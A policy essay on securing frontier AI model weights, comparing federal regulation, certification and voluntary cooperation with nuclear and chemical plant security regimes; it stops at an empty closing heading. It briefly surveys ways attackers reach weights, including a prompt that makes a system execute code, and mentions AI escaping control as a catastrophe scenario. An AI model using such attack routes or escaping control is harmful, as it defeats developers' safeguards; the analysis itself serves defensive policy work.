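# Governing the security of frontier AI: federal regulation, public-private partnership, industry consortia and voluntary cooperation

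## What frontier AI security protects and why firms may underinvest in it

Frontier AI security is the protection of the most capable AI models, and of the companies that build them, against theft, sabotage and misuse. A frontier model is one at least as capable as the best models in existence when it is built. Only a small number of companies train such models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and in the United States each still decides largely for itself how well to guard them. Whether that should continue is a question of policy. Proposals for AI borrow heavily from nuclear power, chemicals, health care, electricity and card payments, where governments and industry bodies have already pushed companies to meet security standards.

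### What there is to protect

Discussions of frontier AI security focus mostly on a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American policy research organisation RAND, gives two reasons for putting them first. The first is that the weights are the product of all the expensive work. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The second is that a thief who copies the weights needs little else to run the model. He needs its architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computing power, which in 2024 cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. He also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits.

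The second reason is that weights are practical to protect. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and few employees need to read them in full, so a company can keep them in a few places and monitor the data leaving those places. An architecture is harder to contain because it is small enough for an engineer to remember, and much training data comes from public sources.

Frontier AI security also covers algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make one developer's models better than another's. These exist in source code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and a brief conversation can be enough to pass one on. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them and proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting them. Infrastructure needs protection too, because an intruder may want to alter a model rather than copy it.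 Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that someone who modifies the weights could remove the safeguards trained into them.

Outsiders can sometimes gain access to a model without stealing its weights. In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models, according to the security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The key worked for about two weeks on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of the breach, and nobody reached the weights.

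### Attackers and security levels

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, and sorts them into nine groups. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting unpatched software, guessing passwords or finding a forgotten second copy of the data on a badly protected server. Some are specific to AI, such as a prompt that makes the system execute code. Others involve no hacking, such as bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired, armed break-in and military takeover. The equipment for an attack can be inexpensive, since a $180 USB cable can give an attacker remote control of a device.

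The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security staff and 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies, and asked how likely different attackers were to succeed with each method of attack against an average technology company. Their scale has five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker that a system could probably defeat. The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but agreed much less about states, whose best operations seldom become public, so the lower levels are better supported than the higher ones.

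| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably defeat |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

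The measures build on one another. SL1 is roughly what a company gets from a good cloud provider, multifactor login and staff training. SL2 keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops, and adds logging and outside tests. At SL3 the company has to assume that an attacker may already work there, so staff can reach the weights only through narrow software interfaces, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. SL4 isolates the storage and uses hardware to cap how fast data can leave it, so that copying terabytes would take too long to go unnoticed. A first revision of a dedicated standard for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. It describes the attackers as institutions with expertise years ahead of anything publicly known.

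Developers disclose little about where they stand on this scale. Anthropic uses its own standard, ASL-3, which it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). According to rud.is's summary of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic aims its weight protections at criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not at sophisticated insiders or states that use novel chains of attack. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar of protecting against those attackers. On RAND's scale, this falls short of SL4 and, because it excludes sophisticated insiders, arguably short of a full SL3. The report lists ten controls, including bandwidth limits on outgoing data and two-party approval for access to weights, but Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the controls.

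Google publishes recommended security levels for the whole field and says its own security may often exceed them. For models that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 plus extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI development and SL4 for one that could replace any of its own teams working on AI capabilities. Anthropic's policy also names SL4 as a goal for the industry, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In an undated talk titled *Security*, Thiergart put most frontier developers between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This was her own estimate, since nobody states it publicly.

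On the best available evidence, leading developers are at least one security level below what two of them think the most dangerous models will need. Anthropic expects securing models to get harder. New data centres widen the area to defend, and when a developer closes a legitimate route to copying its models, theft becomes a more attractive alternative.

### Why a firm may spend too little

One explanation for the gap is that SL4 is difficult. Another is that a company acting sensibly in its own interest would not pay for it. Economists have a standard way to show this, a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002, in which a firm weighs the cost of protection against the loss it expects from a breach. Call the loss L, the chance of a breach without further spending v, the spending z, and the effectiveness of that spending a. In a simple version of the model, spending z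 lowers the chance of a breach from v to v/(az + 1). The firm therefore picks the z that minimises

z + vL/(az + 1)

Each additional dollar spent on protection reduces expected loss by less than the one before. The sum of protection spending and expected loss is smallest when one more dollar of protection saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens at z = (√(avL) − 1)/a.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of theft is 20 percent (v = 0.2) and a is 0.1 for each $1 million spent. If theft would cost the firm $500 million, avL is 10 and the firm should spend about $22 million, which cuts the chance of theft to about 6 percent. Its shareholders have no reason to want more. But suppose the theft would cost society $50 billion, because the thief uses the model to attack hospitals or power grids. By the same formula, the firm should then spend about $306 million,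 which cuts the chance of theft to about 0.6 percent. Even a careful firm may stop at $22 million, because it doesn't pay for most of the damage. That leaves society with an expected loss of about $3.2 billion, which a further $285 million would have cut to about $0.3 billion.

The gap widens against strong attackers. If each dollar is a tenth as effective, as it might be against an intelligence agency, the firm's best choice is to spend nothing extra, while society's best choice rises to $900 million. This is consistent with developers preparing for criminals and declaring the most capable states out of scope, although the technical difficulty of defending against those states would produce the same pattern.

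*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND study, is the most systematic comparison of ways to close this gap. It rests part of its case on Gordon, Loeb and Zhou's 2015 extension of the model, and adds two arguments about how firms affect each other. The first is that one firm with weak security can endanger all the others, as on an electric grid, where this risk eventually led utilities to accept common standards. AI developers are not connected in this way, so the comparison is loose. It does hold for theft, because someone who wants a frontier model rarely needs a particular one and can target whichever developer guards its model worst. Google accepts this point, writing that its recommended levels "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". But the same document lets Google treat a lower level as adequate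 if it matches what others apply to similar models. If every developer kept such a clause, the least careful could end up setting the level for all.

Firms may also underinvest in security because it slows them down. Access controls and reviews take up researchers' time, and a company that believes its rivals are skipping them has a reason to skip them too. Mitch and colleagues point to former employees of AI companies who described a lax attitude to safety and security, driven by a wish not to lose time. This evidence is thin, since it comes from a press report from early 2024. Competition can also lead companies to strengthen security. Anthropic says it hoped its own policy would start a "race to the top", and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies of 11 developers covered model weight security. But a published policy doesn't bind a company once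 it becomes expensive to keep.

### The case against outside rules, and against guarding weights at all

Companies already know that their weights are valuable. The weights are their main product, and a humiliating theft would drive customers away. They also employ some of the best engineers in the world. In the Gordon-Loeb model, if the firm's own loss rises from $500 million to $5 billion, it will spend $90 million on security without any prompting. The case for government intervention depends on how far the private loss falls short of the public one, and both sides are guessing about that. A company whose model is stolen still has the model, so it loses its lead over competitors rather than its product, which suggests a modest private loss. The public loss is even harder to estimate. Mitch and colleagues concede that there is little precedent for a security lapse at an AI company seriously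 harming society, whereas regulators of nuclear plants and power grids had accidents and blackouts to reason from. If the $50 billion in the example should be $1 billion, a government has much less to correct.

Strict security rules can also do damage, because they favour companies that can afford compliance departments and may slow American developers while Chinese ones carry on. Google makes a similar argument for going no higher than SL2+ for models that greatly assist cyberattacks. It accepts that states might want to steal such models but expects automated defence to offset some of the harm. It concludes that the burden stricter security would place on innovation is probably not justified.

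A more radical objection is that model weights can't be kept secret for long. Alec Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, compares them with the source code of Unix, an operating system that AT&T owned and licensed to universities under severe legal restrictions. Researchers needed the code, so they largely ignored the restrictions and passed copies around. This went on for about twenty years, until the free system Linux became a credible replacement around 1995 and the secret stopped being worth much. In his view, attempts to control cryptography and the copying of music and films followed the same course. With AI, he writes, less than two years passed between the first leak of a big company's model and hobbyists running 671-billion-parameter models on $1,500 PCs. He accepts RAND's advice for protecting a personnel database but thinks it useless for weights, and he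 expects the winners to be those who publish openly and stay ahead by moving fast.

Much of this is about who wins a market rather than who gets a dangerous tool. Unix source code couldn't help anyone attack a power grid. Even a temporary secret may be worth keeping if software companies use the time to fix the flaws that a new model can find.

Open-weight models, which anyone may download, now trail the best closed ones by only months. rud.is goes further and considers the freely available GLM 5.3 as capable as Anthropic's invitation-only Mythos 5. RAND itself says that securing copies of a model has no value once the model is public. If an attacker could wait for a free equivalent, then, security delays them only by those months. That delay may matter little for a model that writes slightly better phishing emails. It would matter a great deal for a model that can do AI research by itself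 because, by Google's reasoning, a thief with enough computing power could quickly use it to reach far stronger capabilities. Muffett's objection therefore weakens the case for guarding every frontier model to the same standard more than the case for guarding the most dangerous ones very well.

### The RAND comparison and its vocabulary

If some developers do need outside pressure, the next question is what kind. Mitch and colleagues looked for answers in existing American compliance regimes, which set security requirements, check whether firms meet them and act when they don't. They chose regimes that differ in who leads them, what they protect and whether joining is voluntary. They say they reviewed seven, but their first table lists eight: regimes for chemical plants, the power grid, nuclear reactors, health records, payment cards, contractors with classified information, defence contractors,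 and cloud services used by federal agencies. The last, known as FedRAMP, is missing from the table that compares the cases, which is slightly awkward because one of the study's main proposals is to extend FedRAMP.

The study also included 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, held between January and March 2025, as a new administration was taking office. Some federal officials were reluctant to talk, and few of the interviewees worked at an AI company at the time. The questions were mainly about which protections developers find hardest and where government could help, so the interviews provide more evidence about cooperation than about regulation.

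A bigger limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that firms publish too little about their security performance for the study to establish which regime produces the best security. The study also looked only at industries that have a regime, without comparing them to a similar industry that has none. Its lessons are therefore about what makes firms comply, which does not necessarily make them hard to steal from.

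Within those limits, the study usefully divides a regime into four parts. Leadership and capacity means a body with the legal authority, money and expertise to run the regime. Requirements set out what firms must do to protect their systems, data and premises. Verification means checking that they do it, through audits, inspections, incident reports or automated scans. Enforcement is what follows a failure, from a corrective action plan (a dated list of things to fix) to fines, public naming or the loss of a contract or licence. The researchers found that where one of the four is weak, fewer firms comply and more gaps remain.

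Security requirements come in three types, and most regimes mix them. A prescriptive standard specifies which measure to use and how to use it, such as a particular method of encryption. It is easy to understand and check, but it encourages firms to treat security as a checklist. An outcome-based standard sets a goal, such as keeping state hackers from accessing the model weights, and leaves the method to the firm. A risk-informed standard imposes stricter requirements on firms that pose more danger. Outcome-based and risk-informed standards adapt better to unusual sites and new threats, but they require competent inspectors to judge each firm's plan, and small firms struggle to write one.

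The study describes four approaches for AI and ranks them in this order by the security they would achieve. Under federal regulation, a statute requires every developer above a threshold to meet security standards. Under authorization for federal use, developers must meet standards to sell to federal agencies. Under industry certification, a consortium of developers writes the standards and certifies members who meet them. Under voluntary cooperation, developers regulate themselves, and the government offers standards, intelligence, testing and staff vetting.

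The phrase "public-private partnership" is confusing here because it has two meanings. Mitch and colleagues use it for voluntary cooperation, but it can also mean the bargain over federal business. A developer that falls short under that bargain can lose its federal customers, while under voluntary cooperation it would lose no government benefit.

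## Nuclear power: licences, a defined attacker and mock attacks

To run a commercial reactor in the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, and must show how it will protect the plant. Mitch and colleagues count nuclear power and chemicals among the industries where government acted to prevent a catastrophe. Power grids, health records and payment cards got security rules after repeated failures. Federal regulation of frontier AI would have to be preventive, as it was for nuclear power.

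The NRC developed most of its security rules between 2002 and 2009, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to revise them. The rules in force at that time started from a description of the attacker.

### The attacker and the security plan

Section 73.1 of the NRC's regulations, in title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), describes the strongest attacker that the operator must be able to defeat. Regulators call this the design basis threat. For sabotage of a reactor, it is a group of well-trained people who are willing to kill or be killed and who know which equipment to destroy. They may split up and enter at several points. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, and an employee may help them by passing on information or joining the attack. The operator must also prepare for insiders acting alone, bombs in vehicles and boats,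 and a cyberattack. The NRC keeps the number of attackers and the size of the bombs secret.

Under 10 CFR 73.55, the operator writes a security plan for defeating this attacker, and the NRC has to approve it. The main, outcome-based requirement is that the plant must be able to detect, assess, intercept and neutralise the attackers before they cause significant damage to the reactor core or sabotage the spent fuel. The regulation also prescribes some specific measures, including at least ten armed responders at all times and at least two physical barriers that an intruder must cross to reach vital equipment. The operator can't later weaken the plan without the NRC's consent.

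The operator decides what to guard by identifying "target sets", which are minimum combinations of pumps, power supplies and other equipment whose loss would probably damage the core. The guards succeed if at least one item in every set survives. This is one of the more useful ideas for AI, because a developer could list the combinations of accounts, machines and approvals that an intruder would need to copy the weights, and then protect at least one element of each combination.

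The NRC's 2009 cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires operators to protect the computers that support a plant's safety, security and emergency functions against cyberattacks up to and including the design basis threat. NRC guidance describes nested network levels in which data may flow only outward from the most critical systems, so that nobody outside can send commands to them. Operators submitted their plans in 2009 but did not finish implementing them until around 2017.

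AI developers can't simply copy that design, because allowing data to flow only outward stops sabotage but not theft. They have to restrict outbound data even though their models send answers to customers all day. The eight-year timetable would fit AI even less well, since it would span several generations of models.

### Inspections and mock attacks

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant and moves them on after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the staff they watch. Security specialists also visit. Inspectors grade each finding by colour, from green for minor problems to red for the worst. For security findings, the agency tells the public only whether the grade was green or worse, because the details could help an attacker. It can fine an operator more than $300,000 per violation per day and suspend or revoke its licence.

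Operators also report performance indicators, including one for security that measures how often alarms and cameras around the plant fail. It averages the share of the past year in which guards had to stand in for broken intrusion detectors and the same share for cameras, each adjusted for the size of the system. A result above 0.08 brings extra attention from the NRC. The number is easy to collect and hard to dispute, but plants rarely cross the threshold, and a plant whose cameras all work could still fail to stop an armed attack.

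Mock attacks, which the NRC calls force-on-force exercises, test that more directly. Inspectors study the plant and its target sets, discuss possible attacks with the operator, and plan the scenarios. A team of mock attackers with laser-equipped weapons then tries to reach a complete target set and simulate its destruction. If the attackers succeed, the inspectors don't leave until the operator has put temporary protection in place. The operator must also run its own exercises every year.

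In the 1990s mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants they tested, although each plant knew the date in advance. The NRC nevertheless cancelled the programme in 1998, and restored it only after a member of its staff objected and the press covered the story. In 2005 Congress required the exercises at least once every three years, along with an annual report on the results. The public version of the report gives totals without naming the plants that did badly, so outsiders can follow the industry's performance but not an individual operator's.

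A check of paperwork would have missed those weaknesses, which is the best argument for giving AI developers a similar test. But the nuclear exercises also have known flaws. In 2004 the industry chose Wackenhut, a security company that supplied the guards at about half of the plants, to supply the mock attackers as well. Critics saw a conflict of interest, and the 2005 law required the NRC to mitigate such conflicts. The advance notice is another problem, because an announced exercise tests guards when they are most alert. In 2007 a guard at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania filmed colleagues asleep on duty. The NRC, which had resident inspectors at the plant throughout, had already received a written warning and passed it to the operator, which found nothing. The agency acted only after a television station obtained the film.

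Industry may also influence how the regulator defines the attacker. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) that, after companies objected, NRC staff removed or reduced some of the threats they had first proposed for the design basis threat. The auditors did not show that the companies were wrong, but they warned that the process made it look as if the NRC had asked what the industry was willing to defend against. They recommended that the staff who assess threats should not also collect the industry's comments. An AI regulator would face the same pressure, since developers know best what each defence would cost them.

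### Enemies of the United States

The design basis threat has an upper limit. Under 10 CFR 50.13, an applicant for a reactor licence does not have to protect against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted this rule in 1967, when a Florida utility wanted to build reactors at Turkey Point, south of Miami. A local opponent, Paul Siegel, argued that the utility should have to protect the reactors against an attack from Cuba. The commission answered that defending the country was the job of the armed forces, and that a private company could not do it or obtain the secret information needed to plan for it. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968.

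The NRC drew a similar line after 2001, setting the design basis threat at what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat. In 2007 it declined to make operators defend against attack from the air, reasoning that airport security and the military were responsible for stopping hijacked aircraft. Another appeals court accepted this in 2009. The NRC did require designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner's impact, which a private company can do.

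This precedent weakens the case for the strictest AI security proposals. Even in nuclear power, the industry the US regulates most heavily for security, the government has never required a private company to defeat a foreign state by itself. If AI rules copied 10 CFR 50.13 exactly, developers would not have to defend against the state attackers who define SL4 and SL5, the top two levels on RAND's scale.

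The reasoning behind the exemption is weaker for hacking, however. An army that attacks a reactor in Florida first has to get past the US armed forces, whereas a foreign intelligence service can reach a company's servers directly. A company under attack often can't tell whether the intruder is a criminal or a state, so a duty that depends on the attacker's identity is hard to apply. The government can respond to an assault on a reactor while it is under way, but it can't retrieve weights that a thief has already copied.

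It would be better to divide responsibility between developers and the government by an attacker's capability than by its identity. A regulator could apply the NRC's test of what a private force can reasonably be expected to defeat. It could then require developers to stop the routine operations of state-backed hackers, while the government took on more of the work against top-priority operations. Anthropic has admitted that no frontier developer yet meets the bar for sophisticated state attacks, which suggests that developers would need time to stop even the routine operations. The regulator could raise the requirement as companies and their tools improved.

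### How the NRC weighs cost

The NRC weighs costs against benefits in a regulatory analysis for most new rules. For safety rules, engineers can estimate how often an accident would happen and how much radiation people would receive. In guidance from 2022, the agency values each person-rem avoided (one rem of radiation to one person) at $5,200. It can't calculate the benefits of security rules in the same way because nobody can say how often terrorists will attack a given plant. Instead, it describes those benefits largely in words and relies on judgement, as an AI regulator would have to.

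The backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, limits the new requirements the NRC can impose on plants that already have a licence. Each new requirement must substantially increase protection of the public or of national security, and that increase must justify the cost. The rule gives investors some assurance that the agency won't keep changing its demands after they have paid for a reactor.

However, the NRC must order a change, whatever it costs, if a plant needs it for "adequate protection", and the agency may redefine what counts as adequate. An appeals court ruled in 1987 that the NRC can't consider cost in setting that standard. After the September 2001 attacks, the agency used this exception to order stronger security at every plant without first showing that the benefits outweighed the cost.

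A backfit rule for AI would ease developers' fear of endless new demands, but it would suit a stable technology better than a fast-moving one. Reactors run for decades on much the same design. If an AI regulator had to prove a substantial and cost-justified gain each time attackers learned a new technique, its rules would soon be out of date. An exemption for changes needed for "adequate protection" would prevent this only if it covered most changes, and the backfit rule would then protect developers very little.

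### Did regulation slow nuclear power?

Opponents of strict AI rules often cite nuclear power as an industry stifled by regulators, and they have some evidence. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing its design for NRC approval. American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders from the 1970s on, and rules that changed during construction forced some builders to redo finished work.

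But many of the cancellations came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when growth in electricity demand had slowed and interest rates had risen. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that the cost of reactor containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety regulation accounted for only part of the rise. Low productivity on building sites also contributed. NuScale got its approval, but its first project still collapsed in 2023 as the expected price of its electricity rose. Regulation probably made reactors slower and more expensive to build, but it was one of several causes.

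Almost all of this concerns safety rules, which govern how a reactor must be designed and built. Security rules can't have caused the slump, because the strict ones arrived more than twenty years after it began. They mainly add running costs, above all for guards. Those costs could be a heavy burden for small new reactors, since ten armed responders cost a 50-megawatt plant twenty times as much per megawatt as a 1,000-megawatt plant. When AI developers fear that rules on testing and release will delay their models, their concern is also about safety rules. Restrictions on who may access model weights slow researchers down too, but the nuclear record offers little evidence about how much.

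The Trump administration sided with the critics. The May 2025 order gave the NRC 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and told it to reconsider the radiation model behind its safety limits. The order also required the agency to revise its security rules and its oversight of operating plants to cut "unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks, with final rules due by November 2026. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson. The NRC had long been the standard example of an independent expert regulator, so anyone proposing a similar body for AI now has to allow for a president who wants it to move faster.

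### Applying the model to AI

The comparison with nuclear power has become more popular as models have grown more capable. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that a former safety lead at OpenAI wants releases of frontier models to involve "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Bhardwaj) also suggests that AI companies learn from the nuclear industry. The MONITOR Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

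In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) call nuclear energy the most direct parallel to AI among the four industries they examine. They compare a reactor meltdown with an AI system that escapes control, since either could cause more damage than the industry could pay for, but they accept that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. They also warn that before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japanese operators followed formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable knowledge about risks, a warning that applies to security too.

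Kierans and colleagues also recommend learning from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. They think a similar cap could lead AI developers to accept strict standards voluntarily. By itself, though, a cap reduces the loss a company expects from a disaster, so its chosen security spending would fall even further short of what society needs. The cap makes sense for reactors because operators must meet the NRC's rules anyway.

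The United States has 54 nuclear power plants and far fewer frontier developers, so a regulator could know each developer well. The comparison is weaker on what each has to guard. Reactor operators worry mostly about sabotage, and the closer match for model weights is the small group of fuel facilities that hold weapons-usable material. The NRC has a second design basis threat for these facilities, covering theft, and its strictest rules begin at about 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 2 kilograms of plutonium. Staff can detect a theft by weighing and counting the material, but copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so a developer has to catch the theft as it happens.

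Nuclear engineers also know from decades of operation and several bad accidents which failures damage a core, and target sets depend on that knowledge. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a model might cause a catastrophe. Theft of a model is easier to analyse because the thief's goal is known and specialists can rehearse the theft. It is therefore easier to apply defined attackers and mock attacks to AI security than to apply nuclear safety engineering to the behaviour of models.

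*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy document published in November 2026, borrows more from the nuclear system than any other proposal. It proposes a common scale of AI hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would draw up the scale within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and check whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse. Their remit would exclude content moderation and business decisions.

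The scale imitates the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The nuclear categories rest largely on the quantity of radioactive material. Under the department's 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a facility in the lowest category and 900 grams in the next. No similar quantity measures a model's danger, so officials would have to test what it can do, and the results may change when users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. The hazard categories also measure the harm an accident could do. The department uses a separate scale to protect material from thieves, based on how useful the material would be for a weapon, and that scale would be a better pattern for model weights.

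Resident examiners would have an advantage over outside auditors because they could see security decisions while a model was still in training. But the proposal has no design basis threat. Without one, an examiner who found that a company's safeguards would stop a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service would have no rule for deciding whether the company had passed.

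## Chemical plants: outcome standards and a law that lapsed

In 2007, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began regulating security at places that make, use or store dangerous chemicals. It had to start with tens of thousands of sites, whereas the NRC oversees only a few dozen nuclear plants. The DHS programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), picked out the most dangerous sites and let each decide how to meet a common set of standards. The law behind CFATS expired in July 2023, and since then the government has offered these sites only voluntary help.

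### One facility's path through CFATS

The CFATS rule listed 322 chemicals and set the amount of each that would bring a facility to the department's attention, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) explained in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013). The threshold for butane, which might burn or explode on site, was 10,000 pounds. For oxygen difluoride, a poisonous gas that a university might buy for research, it was only 15 pounds, because a thief could use a small amount as a weapon.

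According to GAO's 2020 report, also titled *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, the university next had 60 days to fill in an online survey about its chemicals and how it stored them. DHS used the answers to decide whether the site was high-risk and, if so, placed it in one of four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous. The university then had 120 days to submit an assessment of its vulnerabilities and a site security plan. The plan had to show how existing and planned measures would meet 18 standards, including ones for the perimeter, access to the chemicals, staff screening and cybersecurity.

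Analysts reviewed the plan on paper. Inspectors then visited to check it against the site and worked with the university to correct it. Once DHS approved the plan, the university had to carry it out. Inspectors came back 12 to 18 months later and, in principle, every two years after that. If they found a fault, DHS set a deadline for fixing it and could fine a facility that missed the deadline.

The 18 standards were outcome-based, and Mitch and colleagues use a university to show why that helps. A prescriptive rule might demand a perimeter fence or wall, which makes little sense around an open campus. Under CFATS, the university could instead control who entered the one building that held the chemicals. AI developers differ too. One may keep its weights in its own data centre while another rents space from a cloud company. A requirement that no single employee can copy the weights would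 suit both, while a detailed rule about guards and gates would suit only the first.

### Sorting sites by danger

Most sites went no further than the survey. DHS had reviewed about 40,000 of them by January 2013 and judged 4,400 to be high-risk. Of the roughly 3,500 that had a final tier by then, 117 were in Tier 1 and 1,932 in Tier 4. The number of high-risk sites later fell to about 3,200. Sites moved in and out of the programme as their stocks changed, so the number may have fallen partly because companies kept fewer dangerous chemicals, which would have improved security.

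About 90 percent of the sites with a final tier were covered because someone might steal their chemicals, and 10 percent because of a possible release or sabotage. CFATS is therefore a closer parallel to protecting model weights than reactor security is. Officials couldn't know where a thief would use a stolen chemical, so they assumed he would use it where it would do the most harm. The same assumption would be reasonable for a stolen model.

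GAO criticised the early tiers because DHS counted only human casualties, not economic damage, and treated every site as equally easy to attack. DHS had collected information on each site's defences but didn't use it, because companies tended to overstate or understate their weaknesses. The second criticism is debatable, because if good defences could move a site to a lower tier with weaker requirements, companies would have a reason to exaggerate them. An AI regulator would do better to base a developer's tier on the harm its model could do in the wrong hands, and to judge the defences when it reviews the security plan.

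Even a tier based on harm depends on accurate data. Anderson (2019), a GAO official, told a Senate committee that DHS had relied on unverified figures from facilities to judge how far a toxic cloud would spread. The Washington Times (2015) reported that one site with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia said its danger zone extended 0.9 miles, while investigators calculated 2.4 miles or more, which would cover at least seven times the area. AI developers would also report their own figures, such as the computing power used in training, and a regulator would need some way to check them.

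### Too few reviewers and old guidance

Letting sites choose their own measures means somebody has to judge thousands of different plans, and DHS was not ready for that. By late 2012 the department had spent about $442 million on CFATS and approved 18 plans. In an internal memo that leaked in 2011, the programme's director had already complained of a shortage of skilled staff and an overcomplicated review.

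The first reviewers had no guidance on how to weigh a plan as a whole, so they used the 18 standards as a checklist, which was the opposite of what Congress intended. DHS then had each plan pass from one specialist to the next, and a single person did the final quality check on thousands of plans. In July 2012 it switched to teams whose members reviewed a plan at the same time, and it began sending inspectors to help facilities fix inadequate plans.

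GAO still expected the remaining 3,120 plans to take seven to nine years at the planned rate of 30 to 40 a month. By November 2013 DHS had approved 362 plans, covering about 8 percent of the regulated sites (Congressional Research Service, *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, 2014). The pace then improved a great deal, and in April 2015 about 900 plans remained, or nine to twelve months of work. Even so, DHS took about nine years after publishing the rule to finish its first round of approvals.

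A regulator of frontier AI would have only a handful of plans to review, but it could still struggle, because few people can judge whether a developer's defences would stop a skilled intruder, and AI companies pay those people well. CFATS was also short of cybersecurity expertise. In 2019 the programme had 136 inspectors but only two expert cyber analysts at headquarters. Its rules called for an analyst's expertise at sites that relied heavily on networked systems to control their chemicals, an estimated 4 percent of the total, or about 130 sites.

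In 2020, GAO found that nobody had reviewed the cybersecurity guidance that facilities and inspectors used since May 2009, when it was issued. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that by then ran CFATS, responded by setting up a review process with quarterly updates. AI security guidance left unreviewed for as long would now date from 2016, before the first GPT model. An outcome-based standard can stay the same for years, but the examples of how to meet it need regular revision, and the law should specify who revises them and how often.

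### What CFATS achieved and what it cost

Approving a site's security plan was not enough to keep the site secure. Shortly before the programme ended, CISA was inspecting about 160 sites a month. More than a third of the inspections turned up security gaps, according to Kelly Murray, then CISA's head of chemical security, in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023). Inspectors found, for example, intrusion alarms that nobody monitored and missing background checks.

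It is much harder to say how far CFATS reduced the danger. DHS credited it with raising facilities' security measures by almost 60 percent (Bulk Transporter, *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*), but a site can add many measures and still be easy to rob. In 2018 GAO asked DHS to track how much less vulnerable the sites became, and by April 2020 DHS still wasn't doing so. An AI regulator could measure the change in vulnerability by having a red team attack each developer before and after the rules take effect.

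Staff screening produced firmer numbers. CISA required four checks on anyone with unescorted access to the chemicals or other critical parts of a site: identity, criminal record, right to work and terrorist ties. Companies could do the first three themselves but needed the government for the fourth, because it doesn't let private employers search its terrorist watchlist. DHS took until December 2015 to start these checks at the highest-risk sites and extended them to the rest in 2019. It screened about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026).

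The checks cost the government about $500,000 a year, or roughly $300,000 for each match. A match doesn't prove that the person planned an attack, and nobody can say how many attacks the screening prevented. But the cost is small compared with the damage one insider could do at such a site. Like chemical plants, AI developers worried about foreign spies on their staff depend on the government because it holds the relevant records.

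Complying with CFATS seems to have cost companies less than officials expected. In a notice in the Federal Register (2020), CISA put the programme's actual costs 83 percent below the 2007 estimate. That figure for actual costs is probably too low. CISA counted the improvements that facilities listed as planned, and assumed that measures already in place when they wrote their plans had nothing to do with CFATS, as the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2020) pointed out. The total would therefore leave out, for example, a fence that a company put up in 2008 because it knew the rules were coming.

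### The lapse

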